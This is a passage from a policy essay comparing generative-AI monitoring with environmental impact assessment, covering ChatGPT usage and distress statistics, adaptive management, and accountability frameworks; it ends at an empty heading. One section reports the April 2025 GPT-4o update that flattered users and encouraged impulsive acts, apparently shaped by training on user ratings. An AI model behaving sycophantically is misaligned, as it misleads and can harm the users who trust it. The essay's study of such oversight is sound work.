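When the researchers ran PuLSE on the old posts as if they were arriving live, it raised an alert about therapy as early as 29 October 2024, five and a half months after GPT-4o's release. About six months after the alert, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users excessively, which brought the model's behaviour to wide public attention.

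The public had some warning before the alert would have appeared. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, the safety document it published in August 2024, had about 300 words on emotional reliance, and newspapers were already running individual stories about AI therapy that autumn. PuLSE could have added evidence of steady growth, which neither the card nor the newspapers had given the public.

Dai and colleagues also knew in hindsight that therapy was the theme to watch. A monitor in 2024 would have had to pick it out from 64 themes. A theme about gratitude towards ChatGPT would have triggered an alert at about the same time, and few people would have thought it important. The alert for therapy also depended on how the theme was worded. The version that the program learned in March 2023 never triggered an alert, but the version it relearned in April 2024 did.

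Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated. They tend to post about what is new or upsetting, so a theme's share of posts can differ greatly from its share of use. Some people with AI partners post in their own forums, and the most isolated may not post anywhere. But no small group dominated r/ChatGPT. First-time posters wrote around half of each day's posts, and only 32 people posted more than 50 times.

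Other evidence suggests that the trend extends beyond Reddit. Dai and colleagues cite a study by Chowdhury and Garimella that also found growing emotional engagement, in conversations that users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated to researchers. Public posts give researchers an easy way to decide what to investigate next, and the r/ChatGPT monitor now updates every day. But researchers need other data to learn how many people benefit or suffer.

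### What OpenAI publishes about use

Some of that data comes from developers. OpenAI runs a public data programme called Signals and has promised quarterly updates. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) covers the October release, which classifies a million messages a month from July 2024 to September 2026. Over that period, work-related messages fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of the total, and requests for help with writing fell from 34.1% to 21.4%. The share of messages from adults aged 18 to 24 fell from 39.3% to 30.6%, while the share from people aged 65 and over tripled to 2.7%.

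This record is valuable because its categories and sample size stay the same from month to month. But it leaves out users under 18, business accounts, people who have deleted their accounts and people who don't let OpenAI train on their conversations. These gaps matter for anyone studying society. An education ministry couldn't use it to learn about pupils, and people who discuss their most private problems may be among those who opt out of training.

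OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first. OpenAI left out anyone who sent no messages in the first 28 days. It presents the increase as AI benefiting more of humanity, but the same increase would appear if people were becoming dependent on the chatbot or if the chatbot were getting more useful, and the data don't distinguish these explanations.

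OpenAI has also looked at effects. For a study of emotional use published in March 2025, it automatically analysed nearly 40 million interactions and surveyed some of the users about how they felt towards ChatGPT. The study combined usage and impact, two of the three kinds of information, which an outsider would have struggled to do.

The public doesn't see everything that OpenAI learns. Faisal (2026), in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*, summarises a *New York Times* report from November about a document that an employee had shared with the newspaper. According to the document, about 15% of conversations included requests for life advice, nearly half of them about relationships and other interpersonal problems. OpenAI's researchers warned that the chatbot's relationship advice could inflame emotions. The 15% does not contradict the earlier figure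 of just under 2% for companionship and social-emotional issues, because the earlier figure counts messages rather than conversations and uses different categories. But a reader who had seen only the published figure would have thought personal matters were a much smaller part of ChatGPT's use.

A program classifies the messages for Signals, and no person reads them. But *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports that people read some ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that these prompts can include sensitive personal information. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it was supposed to review. Better monitoring could therefore intrude more on users' privacy, and a law requiring such monitoring would need to limit who can read which messages.

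### Small rates among 900 million people

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the company's first estimates of how many users show signs of serious mental distress. It covers three kinds of sign, including possible psychosis (losing touch with reality) and mania (an extreme, often reckless, high). In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million but gave no new rates of distress, so the October estimates still appear to be the latest.

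The number of people is the number of users multiplied by the rate. For psychosis or mania:

900,000,000 × 0.0007 = 630,000

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week, at 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 630,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1,350,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1,350,000 |

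The message figure for suicide also includes less explicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The last column assumes the rates did not change between October and February. Its three numbers add up to 3.3 million, but that sum counts some people more than once, since one person can show several signs. Different people may show signs in different weeks, so the total over a year could be much higher than in any one week.

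OpenAI calls such conversations extremely rare, which is true as a share of use. But Jason Nagata, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, says in Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* that even 0.07% of hundreds of millions of users can be "quite a few people". The number of people matters more than the rate for deciding how many counsellors or emergency services might be needed.

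Rare signs are also hard to count accurately. Suppose 500 out of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A program that detects 80% of them finds 400. If it also wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, it adds about 300. The company would report about 700 people, or 0.07%, although the true rate was 0.05% and three in seven of those people would be false positives. These error rates are invented, but OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to find enough real cases.

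These figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Many people are in distress for other reasons, and some of them will talk to a chatbot about it, perhaps with good results. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, researchers would need a baseline and a comparison group.

The same October report estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory answers in these conversations by 65% to 80%. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers. The chatbot's answers have improved by these measures, but OpenAI wrote the definition of a satisfactory answer, and the clinicians rating the answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. This evaluation resembles an environmental compliance check and doesn't show whether the users recovered.

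OpenAI also warns that its methods will change and that future rates may not be comparable with these. A rise of 0.01 percentage points could mean another 90,000 people a week or only a more sensitive detector. It could also come from the change in who uses ChatGPT, since older people and teenagers may show different signs.

### How AI monitoring compares with environmental follow-up

Good environmental follow-up, such as the work at Site C, starts with a forecast and a baseline and keeps measuring the same effect. Monitoring of generative AI has some of these elements but rarely all three for a single effect.

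| Element | Good environmental practice | Generative AI now |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | BC Hydro predicted how far mercury in fish would rise, and when | Developers warn of possible effects on society |
| Baseline | BC Hydro sampled fish before flooding the valley | OpenAI has released monthly records of ChatGPT use since July 2024, but no comparable records of effects |
| Repeated measurement | BC Hydro must test fish every year for ten years | OpenAI updates its usage data regularly, but has published distress rates only once |
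| Effects on people | BC Hydro's readings guide advice on how much fish people can eat | Most published figures describe use or the chatbot's answers |
| Combined effects | Alberta monitors about two dozen oil sands companies together | Each developer counts its own users |
| Funding | Sponsors pay, directly or through a levy | Developers pay for their own studies, and outside researchers depend on grants |
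| Comparison with the forecast | Canada makes it a condition of approval | None of the four laws on AI monitoring requires it for effects on society |
| Publication | Alberta aims to publish an annual report by a fixed date | Developers choose which usage data to publish, and incident reports go to officials |

The middle column shows environmental follow-up at its best, and many projects fall well short of it. Generative AI is also clearly faster to monitor. Alberta's annual reports were years late, while anyone can read yesterday's posts on r/ChatGPT, and OpenAI can count a month's messages within weeks.

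The first row is the most serious problem because, without a forecast, nobody can tell whether later measurements are better or worse than the developer expected. For example, OpenAI's figure for emotional attachment was 0.15%, which would be reassuring if OpenAI had expected 0.5% but should have led to an investigation if it had expected 0.01%.

### Turning a warning into a testable prediction

Such a forecast would fit naturally in the system card, where a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and test results at release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that developers have adopted these documents unevenly and that most organisations don't systematically list how people might misuse their systems. A developer that hasn't listed the possible misuses is unlikely to have predicted how common each will be.

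The GPT-4o card is a fair test because its warning about emotional reliance turned out to be relevant. It reported that early testers had used language that might suggest a bond with the model. It also said that people might form social relationships with the AI and need other people less, which could help the lonely but damage healthy relationships. This was perceptive, but nobody could prove it wrong, because it would hold whether ten people or ten million were affected and it allowed for both benefit and harm. The auditors who checked American environmental statements in the 1980s would have classed it as a vague forecast.

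One system card can't show what every release document contains. Researchers could find out by repeating the American audit on system cards, starting by counting how many claims about society give a number and a date.

The GPT-4o warning could have been written as a prediction like this:

> Over the 12 months after release, adults who use the voice feature at least five days a week will lose, on average, no more than one hour a week of face-to-face time with friends and family, compared with other adults in the same survey. An independent institute will interview 20,000 adults before release and again six and 12 months after it. The developer will pay for the survey, and its head of safety will publish the result within 60 days of the last interview.

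The indicator is the change in face-to-face time, the threshold is one hour a week, and the period is 12 months. The institute must measure the change, and a named person at the developer must publish the result. The institute has to interview people before release because nobody knows who will take up the feature. If 2,000 of the 20,000 become frequent users, and individual changes have a standard deviation of ten hours, the survey could measure the average difference to within about half an hour. The prediction should therefore state how to judge an estimate close to the threshold, for example by counting any central estimate above one hour as a failure.

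Frequent users may differ from other people in ways that change during the year. Someone who has just moved to a new city might see friends less and talk to a chatbot more, without either causing the other. The institute could ask about such events, or a developer could offer the feature to randomly chosen users first.

Such forecasts would often be wrong, since nobody has much experience of predicting a chatbot's effect on friendship, but developers could use the errors to improve later forecasts. A greater danger is that developers would set thresholds so high that they could never exceed them. A regulator could discourage this by asking for a best estimate as well as a limit. A company that expected its frequent users to lose ten minutes a week would then have to explain why it had set the limit at five hours.

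Small companies could fairly object to the cost. At 50 dollars each, 60,000 interviews would cost 3 million dollars, which a large developer could easily afford but a start-up could not. Several developers could share the cost of one panel, which would also let researchers study people who use more than one chatbot.

Meanwhile, a developer could make a prediction that takes less work, using records it already has. OpenAI could forecast the weekly share of users who show heightened emotional attachment and report it every quarter. When it improved its detector for attachment, it could run the old and new versions side by side for a few months so that readers would not mistake the effect of the new method for a change in users.

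## Acting on findings when models change quickly

A developer could report how emotionally attached its users are every quarter and still do nothing when the figure rose. Environmental managers use adaptive management to turn measurements into action. Kwasniak (2010), in *Use and Abuse of Adaptive Management in Environmental Assessment Law and Practice*, explains that this method starts by accepting that nobody can make foolproof predictions about a complex ecosystem, so managers must be able to change course.

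### Indicator, trigger, action, check

Managers choose an indicator and a trigger value. They monitor the indicator, take an agreed action when it reaches the trigger, and then check whether the action worked.

For example, a regulator and a developer might agree that 0.2% of weekly users showing heightened attachment to a chatbot is too many. If the share stays above that level for two quarters, the developer will turn off the chatbot's memory of past conversations for a randomly chosen half of new users. Six months later, it compares attachment in the two halves. If attachment is no lower without memory, memory probably wasn't the cause, and the developer has to try something else.

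This last check separates adaptive management from trial and error. *Decision-making Triggers in Adaptive Management* (Nie and Schultz, 2011), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, warns that managers who keep adjusting without learning why a problem arose may make it worse. It found that most of the official plans it reviewed were really contingency plans, with no control group and little chance of learning anything. Developers can set up a control group far more easily than a biologist studying a river can, because they can change a setting for only half of their users.

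### A salmon farm with limits set in advance

New Zealand King Salmon applied to put nine fish farms in the Marlborough Sounds. Salmon farming adds nitrogen to the water, which can feed harmful blooms of algae. According to the Supreme Court of New Zealand (2014), which later heard an appeal, there was too little baseline data, and the company had not modelled the largest amount of feed it wanted to use. The board that decided the application called this an "astonishing gap" and said that adaptive management could not simply fill it. The board refused five farms and allowed four under strict conditions.

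At the Waitata site, the company could start with up to 3,000 tonnes of feed a year and increase this by at most 1,000 tonnes at a time, to a ceiling of 6,000. Before each increase, it had to operate at the existing maximum for at least three years, meet every environmental standard, and show no statistically significant rise in enrichment, the build-up of nutrients and waste, since the previous year. Reaching the ceiling would therefore take at least nine years. If enrichment went above the standard, the company had to cut the feed or, in serious cases, remove fish until it complied. An independent person would write a yearly report, and the local council had to approve any increase.

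The conditions had two weaknesses. The board postponed the numerical limits for water quality until after more monitoring, although it did fix the objectives and the process for setting those limits. The significance test also favours expansion when data are sparse, because a small sample rarely produces a significant result. A chatbot developer could pass a similar test by surveying very few people.

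The board would accept adaptive management only if the baseline information was good, monitoring was effective, triggers would work before the damage became too great, and the company could still reverse the effects. Many uses of generative AI lack good baseline information, and it is often unclear whether their effects could be reversed.

### A coal mine with the hard question left for later

Scientists warned that Adani's Carmichael coal mine in Queensland, Australia, could permanently dry up the Doongmabulla Springs, which are sacred to the Wangan and Jagalingou people. When the government approved the mine's groundwater plans, the hydrogeologist Adrian Werner said in Scimex's *Major flaws cast aside in Adani coal mine approval* that the source of the springs was still hugely uncertain and that there was "very little detail on what will be done" if mining affected them. *Environmental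 management at the Carmichael Project*, from Bravus (Adani's operating name in Australia), counters that the plan went through ten rounds of government assessment and that the company had definitively identified the aquifer that feeds the springs.

The Conversation's *Australia's learning by doing approach to managing large mines is failing the environment* argues that adaptive management was the wrong method for this mine. Lower groundwater levels can take a long time to affect a spring, and by then the damage may be irreversible.

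The company that runs the Carmichael coal mine had to update its groundwater model within two years of opening the mine. Two national science agencies reviewed the updated model and found that it gave little confidence in the predicted effects. The state environment department then rejected it. The Queensland Department of Environment and Science's *Review of groundwater modelling at Carmichael coal mine* explains that the department then banned underground mining until it had approved a second review of the model. The company had already promised to wait for further studies, but it challenged the order in court in 2023.

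The springs' Indigenous custodians brought a separate case against the state. *Landmark victory restores Doongmabulla Springs case against Carmichael Mine* (Guenzler, 2026) reports that an appeal court restored that case in full in January 2026. The state did not appeal, so the case is going to trial, according to *Doongmabulla Springs case heads to trial after State declines to appeal* (National Indigenous Times).

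The order stopped underground mining before it began, which is a success for follow-up. But the government had let the rest of the mine go ahead without determining how much danger the springs were in. In Marlborough, by contrast, uncertainty about their effects kept the farms small.

### Too much discretion, or too little?

Craig and Ruhl (2014) call adaptive management one of the most "seductive" models for improving regulation. Its critics think officials like it because it lets them approve a project now and keep their options open. Even a precise trigger for action achieves little if the required response is vague. At the Pinedale gas field in Wyoming, a 2008 plan required the federal land agency to respond if the mule deer herd fell by 15% compared with a reference area. Nie and Schultz report that the herd was later less than half its 2001 size. But the agency could choose from a list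 of responses that included improving habitat elsewhere, and conservationists complained that the agency could change the drilling only if the companies agreed.

A timber company's plan to protect fish had an even weaker trigger. The company aimed to fence all the badly damaged stretches of stream by the ninth year. If it had fenced fewer than half of them by the sixth year, it had to speed up enough to finish by the ninth.

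American courts have rejected some vague plans. The Environmental Defense Fund (2018) cites a 2007 ruling against a plan that lacked "definite, certain, or enforceable criteria". In 2011 a judge rejected a federal salmon plan partly because it contained no specific measures for the years after 2013. The judge said that agencies could not "simply promise to figure it all out in the future".

Defenders reply that the alternative may be worse. Barton, a law professor at the University of Waikato, and a co-author argue that decision-makers have to act on incomplete knowledge, and that complex projects need more adjustment than fixed conditions allow. Nie and Schultz want to keep the method but make monitoring and responses enforceable, with deadlines. Their approach seems right for generative AI, since neither a permanent ban nor a permanent approval makes sense for a product that changes every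 few months.

Critics and defenders of adaptive management largely agree that it is unsuitable where harm would be irreversible. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Making Good Use of Adaptive Management* supports the method in general but calls it inappropriate when a decision cannot be changed later or its outcome cannot be undone.

### Four years against three months

In June 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency said that an environmental impact statement took about four years on average. It proposed a two-year deadline, but Johansson (2026), in *Proposed NEPA Revisions Draw Divided Responses*, found no evidence by late November that the agency had finalized it.

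AI developers work much faster. The study of posts on r/ChatGPT counted 12 major OpenAI releases in the three years to November 2025, or about one every three months. GPT-4o received five major updates in roughly its first year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). New generations take longer, and GPT-5 came out 15 months after GPT-4o.

At those rates, a four-year study would span 16 major releases or 20 updates, but only about three new model generations. Even a two-year study would span eight major releases. This is another reason to assess a sector, such as schools, instead of a single model version.

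### When a late finding is still useful

Suppose that an effect takes 12 months to detect and that a developer replaces its model every six. Version A comes out in January, version B in July, and version C the following January, just as researchers finish measuring the first year. Two replacements have arrived before anyone can act on the finding. If the regulator then takes six months to decide what to do, there will be a third:

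replacements = (months to detect + months to decide) ÷ months between releases = (12 + 6) ÷ 6 = 3

Whether the finding is obsolete depends on what caused the effect. If version A gave the wrong dose for a medicine and version C gives the right one, the model no longer needs fixing, although doctors may still need to find patients who took the wrong dose. But if people see less of their friends because a chatbot is always available, remembers what they say and rarely disagrees, all three versions probably share those features. The finding then still applies to version C, and may also apply to competitors' chatbots.

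Researchers can look for the cause by measuring the effect each time a model is replaced. If frequent users' weekly time with friends fell by an hour over a year, half of it under version A and half under version B, the cause is probably something the versions share. If the whole drop came under version A, that version is the likelier cause, although people may have finished adjusting to chatbots before version B replaced it. Measuring at each replacement requires a larger study, because detecting an effect half as large with the same reliability takes about four times as many people.

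A regulator could also presume that a finding about one version applies to the next unless the developer shows otherwise. For the medicine, the developer could do this in a day with a set of test questions. For friendship, it would need evidence that the new version no longer had the features responsible. The presumption would sometimes be unfair to a developer that had solved the problem but could not yet prove it. But without it, a developer could release an update to escape almost any finding that takes a long time to establish.

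A faster indicator would shorten the delay. The timber company's plan used stream temperature as an early warning instead of counting fish, and required a response to a significant rise of 1°C. An evaluator could test each new version on its release day to measure how much it flatters users. A yearly survey would then show whether flattery predicts users spending less time with friends. If it didn't, the evaluator would need a different test.

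### The five-day life of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

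The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it beforehand liked it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company trusted the users and released it. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification had "an entire section" on avoiding it.

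OpenAI was monitoring its model but had set no trigger for this problem. It has since promised to block a release over such behaviour even when user tests look good. It also thinks the problem may have come from a combination of changes that had each seemed beneficial. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward agreeable answers. Environmental assessors would call the combined result a cumulative effect, here within a single product.

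OpenAI noticed the problem within a weekend because it was obvious in individual conversations. A rollback may not fix slower effects. The share of r/ChatGPT posts about emotional support had been rising since May 2024, almost a year before this update, so restoring an earlier GPT-4o could not have removed whatever was causing the increase.

### What a developer can take back

OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update because it controls the servers that run ChatGPT. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers learned in training, loses that control. It can release a corrected version and ask websites to remove the old one, but it can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. As Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute said of the GPT-4o case, "If this was an open source model, you can't roll these things back." A regulator could still act against companies that use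 the faulty version in their products, though not against everyone who runs it at home.

Open weights help slow research because anyone can retest the original version of a model, even when a finding is published a year late. Developers of hosted models could make this possible for researchers by keeping old versions available to them.

A dam is harder to change than a hosted model because its operator can't move it or fix it with a software update. BC Hydro can change how much water it releases from its Site C dam, but changing a setting won't stop the flooded soil from producing methylmercury.

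A model can have effects that its developer cannot undo by changing or withdrawing it. If pupils never learn to plan an essay because a chatbot does it for them, withdrawing the chatbot will not teach them. Withdrawal can also cause harm, as users' distress at losing GPT-4o in August 2025 suggests. A regulator should therefore consider how easily people can recover from an effect, as well as how quickly the developer can change the model.

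### Dynamic documentation

Most documents about AI models describe them at a single point in time. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert, 2023) proposes documents that developers keep updating, and draws on the history of American environmental impact statements. It praises the rule that agencies had to respond to every public comment, which made their decisions more transparent. But officials considered effects piecemeal, and the statements often became justifications for projects.

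Mehta and colleagues see the same weakness in AI documents. A model card reports how one model performed on chosen tests, but Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 combined several models and safety filters, so a card for each would not have explained how the whole system behaved. Canada's assessment of government algorithms has the opposite problem, because it covers effects but includes very little about the design choices that might cause them.

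Mehta and colleagues build on an earlier proposal called Reward Reports. In these reports, the developer states what it wants the system to achieve, how the system might fail, which outside groups it will deal with and how it uses feedback. The developer also logs every later change. Mehta and colleagues would add regular scores on standard tests of qualities such as accuracy and bias, and would sort users' comments into the same categories.

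OpenAI admits that it did not announce the April 2025 GPT-4o update in advance and that its release notes gave too little detail about the changes. If it had recorded its new use of thumbs-up ratings in a log like this, outsiders who noticed the model's flattery would have had a likely cause to investigate.

The same episode exposes a flaw in the proposal, its heavy reliance on user feedback. Users liked the sycophantic version when they first tried it, and their ratings probably helped cause the problem. The volume of comments would also be hard to handle, since a single American project in 2020 drew about 59,000 and a popular chatbot could attract far more. Most importantly, a developer could keep a perfect log and never act on it. Dynamic documentation would work best as the record for an adaptive management plan that has its own triggers for action.

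### Rolling assessments, reopening clauses and staged release

In a rolling assessment, researchers would keep one study of a product type open for years and add evidence about each new version. They would repeat quick tests at every release and run slower surveys without interruption. To avoid a shifting baseline, they would compare each version with both the previous one and a fixed early one.

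A reopening clause lets an authority revise an approval. The New Zealand salmon farms have 35-year permits, but the council can review their conditions at specified times. Some American conservation agreements instead contain a "no surprises" promise that the government will not demand more land, water or money from a landowner if something unforeseen happens. This promise encourages landowners to take part, but a similar one would be a poor fit for generative AI, because many of the important effects may be unforeseen.

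Most chatbots have no permit, so a clause for reopening the terms would have to go somewhere else, such as a school system's contract with a supplier. Reviews on fixed dates would often come too late, so the contract could instead require one when the product gains a major feature such as voice or memory, when its use doubles, or when an indicator reaches a preset level.

Staged release is the closest match to the salmon farm's feed limits. A developer might offer a feature to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, and expand the release only if agreed indicators stayed within their limits. But OpenAI's trial with a small group did not stop the company from releasing the sycophantic update, because it was measuring whether people liked the update. Like other experiments on individual users, a small trial would also miss most societal harm. If an effect takes a year to appear, each stage would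 have to last a year, which few developers would accept while their competitors moved ahead.

Long stages are easiest to justify before a decision the developer can't reverse, such as publishing a model's weights. The developer could first offer a new model on its own servers for several months, and agree in advance which results would make it withhold the weights. This would delay people who need to run or study the model independently, and it would not catch the slowest effects. But a problem like the one in April 2025 would emerge while the developer could still withdraw the model.

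## Who assesses, who sees the results and who can challenge them

A developer that widens a release only while its indicators stay within limits has an incentive to interpret those indicators favorably. The sponsor of a dam has the same incentive, so environmental law assigns parts of the assessment process to other people.

At Site C, BC Hydro wrote the impact statement, an independent panel reviewed it, residents spoke at the hearings and ministers decided. People who think an approval broke the law can usually go to court. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues say in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that accountability needs an "actor", which explains its project, and a separate "forum", which questions the explanation and can demand changes. Without this separation, an organisation can gradually decide for itself what the law means.

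Assessment and decision-making are less separate in the United States, where the agency responsible for the environmental impact statement also makes the decision, so courts do much of the outside checking. Waters (2026), in *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review*, explains that judges ask whether an agency met its legal duties, not whether they would have made the same choice. Waters also describes a case, argued in October 2026, about whether renewing a hazardous-waste permit requires an environmental review. A law on AI would similarly have to settle whether updating an existing model requires an assessment.

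### The Aarhus Convention

Most European countries and several in Central Asia have joined the Aarhus Convention, a treaty signed in Denmark in 1998. It gives the public three rights:

- *Information:* anyone can ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason, and the authority normally has a month to reply. It can withhold some commercial secrets, but not information about emissions that matters for protecting the environment.
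- *Participation:* people can comment on a proposed project early, "when all options are open", and the authority must take due account of what they say.
- *Access to justice:* people can ask a court or another independent body to review a refusal of information or an approval, and the cost must not be prohibitive. Environmental groups that meet national requirements can bring such cases too.

The last right suits societal harm particularly well, because a group can go to court without finding an injured person to represent. With a similar right for AI, a teachers' association could challenge a careless assessment of a tutoring program even if none of its members had used the program.

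The convention itself would help very little with generative AI. Someone could use it to ask a planning authority for a data centre's energy figures, but not to find out whether chatbot users see less of their friends. The right to information applies mainly to what public authorities hold, and developers hold most of the data about chatbots. A public body, such as the monitoring agency Smuha proposes, would have to collect the data before anyone could request it.

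Early public participation is also harder to arrange once a product is on sale. People could still comment before a school system renews its contract with a supplier or a hospital gives a chatbot a new task.

### When the sponsor pays

An environmental study may need wildlife biologists, archaeologists and chemists, and the sponsor and the authority might not have these specialists on staff. Metcalf and colleagues note that consulting firms often provide them. Since the sponsor usually chooses and pays the firm, a consultant who finds a rare bat on the site may worry that reporting it could lose the firm its next contract.

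A consultant can make a project's damage look smaller without falsifying anything, for example by surveying at the wrong time of year or by comparing the damage with a very large study area. But it is fair for the sponsor to pay for the assessment, and the sponsor knows the project best. The remedy is to separate payment from control, as Alberta does with its oil sands levy. In the Netherlands, an independent commission reviews the quality of environmental studies. The European Union's directive on project assessment requires authorities to avoid conflicts of interest, and an authority that is also the sponsor must separate the two roles.

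Outside evaluators of AI can face similar pressure even if the developer pays them nothing, because they may depend on it for access.

### What AI Now proposed

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), the AI Now Institute's framework, kept most of the roles from environmental assessment but applied them only to public agencies. Before buying a system that makes or supports decisions, an agency would publish the system's purpose, assess its likely effects on fairness and other concerns, and plan how outside researchers could study it in use. The public could comment, then challenge a poor assessment before an oversight body or in court. The agency would repeat the process regularly, perhaps every two years.

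Reisman and colleagues feared that without this outside pressure, the assessment would become a formality. They also describe how the New Orleans police used software to predict crime, which the data company Palantir had given them free of charge. After journalists revealed the arrangement in 2018, the mayor's office let the contract expire. The timing suggests that publicity influenced the decision, though the city might have let the contract expire anyway.

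### Canada's questionnaire

Canada already uses a narrower version. Since April 2019, federal departments have had to complete an assessment before they start using an automated system to make or support administrative decisions. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risk in Canada, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for systems already in use.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the safeguard points takes 15% off its risk score. The final score places the system in one of four impact levels, and higher levels have stricter rules on matters such as peer review and human involvement.

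Suppose a system scores 90 points for risk, which is 53% of the maximum and puts it in Level III, "high impact". With 61 safeguard points, it stays there. With 62, it passes the 80% mark and its risk score falls:

90 × 0.85 = 76.5

That is 45% of the maximum, or Level II, "moderate impact". One extra point for safeguards could therefore relax the rules, even though the system might barely change.

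The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because the department earns no credit, but not for questions about risks, where a department that hasn't investigated a possible harm may get a lower risk score than one that has investigated and found it.

Canada also dropped some of the roles in AI Now's proposal:

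| Role | Typical environmental assessment | AI Now's proposal | Canada's questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the assessment | The sponsor or its consultants | The agency that wants the system | The department that wants the system |
| Checks it | A public authority | The public, outside researchers and an oversight body | Peer reviewers for some systems; the Treasury Board Secretariat oversees compliance |
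| Public comment | Before approval | Before the agency commits itself | The instructions set no comment period |
| Legal challenge | To the approval | To the assessment or the use of the system | People can challenge decisions made with the system |

According to Metcalf and colleagues, Canadian critics complained that the questionnaire's yes-or-no questions do not require a department to explain how its system works. The questionnaire has since changed, and the World Privacy Forum (2024) found that the designers had repeatedly revised its criteria and scoring.

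Departments were slow to comply at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cites an early newspaper report that only one assessment had appeared, from the Treasury Board. Departments have published more since, and some outsiders find them useful. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an immigration lawyer who reads them to understand the systems that affect decisions about clients, such as whether refugees may work. But in one government consultation, stakeholders asked for stronger oversight and for better assessments that were easier to find.

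They also asked for a public register, and the government launched one for AI in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries. Departments used 86% of the systems internally, mostly to work more efficiently. The entries described the technology but generally left out how much discretion staff had, what training they needed and how they handled uncertain results. Das and colleagues warn that such a register could become "a performative compliance exercise". They studied the entries, not the systems or the completed questionnaires, so the paper is better evidence of what the public can learn than of how carefully departments assess risk.

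The lawyer's experience is a good reason to publish assessments, but it does not show that completing the questionnaire led any department to change or abandon a system, which would be the better test of the policy.

### Measured impacts and the harm people suffer

An assessment can also measure the wrong thing. Metcalf and colleagues argue that an "impact" is a stand-in for harm, chosen partly because officials can measure and compare it. An environmental study might record the pollutants in a river but not the illness they cause or the loss to families who no longer swim there.

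One example is a scoring tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which helps officials decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. It predicted whether someone would refer the child to the authorities again and whether the authorities would take the child into foster care. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks pointed out that neither event is abuse. If officials have treated some families unfairly in the past, the tool can learn to predict that treatment and make it look like a measure of danger.

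Their other main example is Facebook's role in Myanmar, from which about 650,000 Rohingya refugees had fled to Bangladesh. In 2018 Facebook worked with a consulting firm to assess its own effects on human rights. The report noted that accounts spreading hate speech "may not be identified and removed". According to Metcalf and colleagues, it mentioned genocide twice and never mentioned the refugee crisis. Facebook removed accounts linked to the military under pressure from the public and the assessment, but no outside body could order it to do more.

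OpenAI's share of satisfactory answers to distressed users is a similar stand-in for their recovery.

Metcalf and colleagues want affected people and several kinds of experts to agree on what to measure, because no single group knows enough. They admit that nobody can be certain an assessment has found every harm, since checking it would require another assessment. Agreement would also take time, and officials still need numbers they can compare from year to year. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the numbers but regularly interview some of the people whose conversations were counted. If users whose conversations counted as satisfactory said that the chatbot had made things worse, the evaluator would know to change the measure.

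### How companies would respond to a duty

AI Now's proposal and Canada's questionnaire leave out most private companies. Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, asks what would happen if companies had to assess their own systems. Such a duty is meant to make developers think about harm early, while changes are still easy to make, and to leave a record of their decisions and reasons.

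Selbst expects a duty to assess impacts to improve products only at companies that feel a social obligation. A company that merely wants to comply will fit the assessment into its existing routines and change little. Its records could still help regulators and the public learn how developers make decisions. For example, a developer might record that it chose the more accurate of two hiring tools although the other treated women and men more equally. Legislators could then write a rule about that choice instead of a general warning about bias.

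A reluctant company can write a vague record too. Selbst suggests studying how developers work and finding the points where they could most easily hand information over. This makes sense, because engineers are probably more honest in a test log they already keep for themselves than lawyers are in a report for a regulator.

Selbst does not claim that assessment is the best possible regulation. Facial recognition, for instance, may need direct limits. Reformers may also get only one chance to pass a law and could waste it on a weak one. Selbst's case is strongest where the public knows that harm is possible but has no other way to find out which design decisions cause it, a situation that describes generative AI fairly well.

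### What developers publish and what outsiders find

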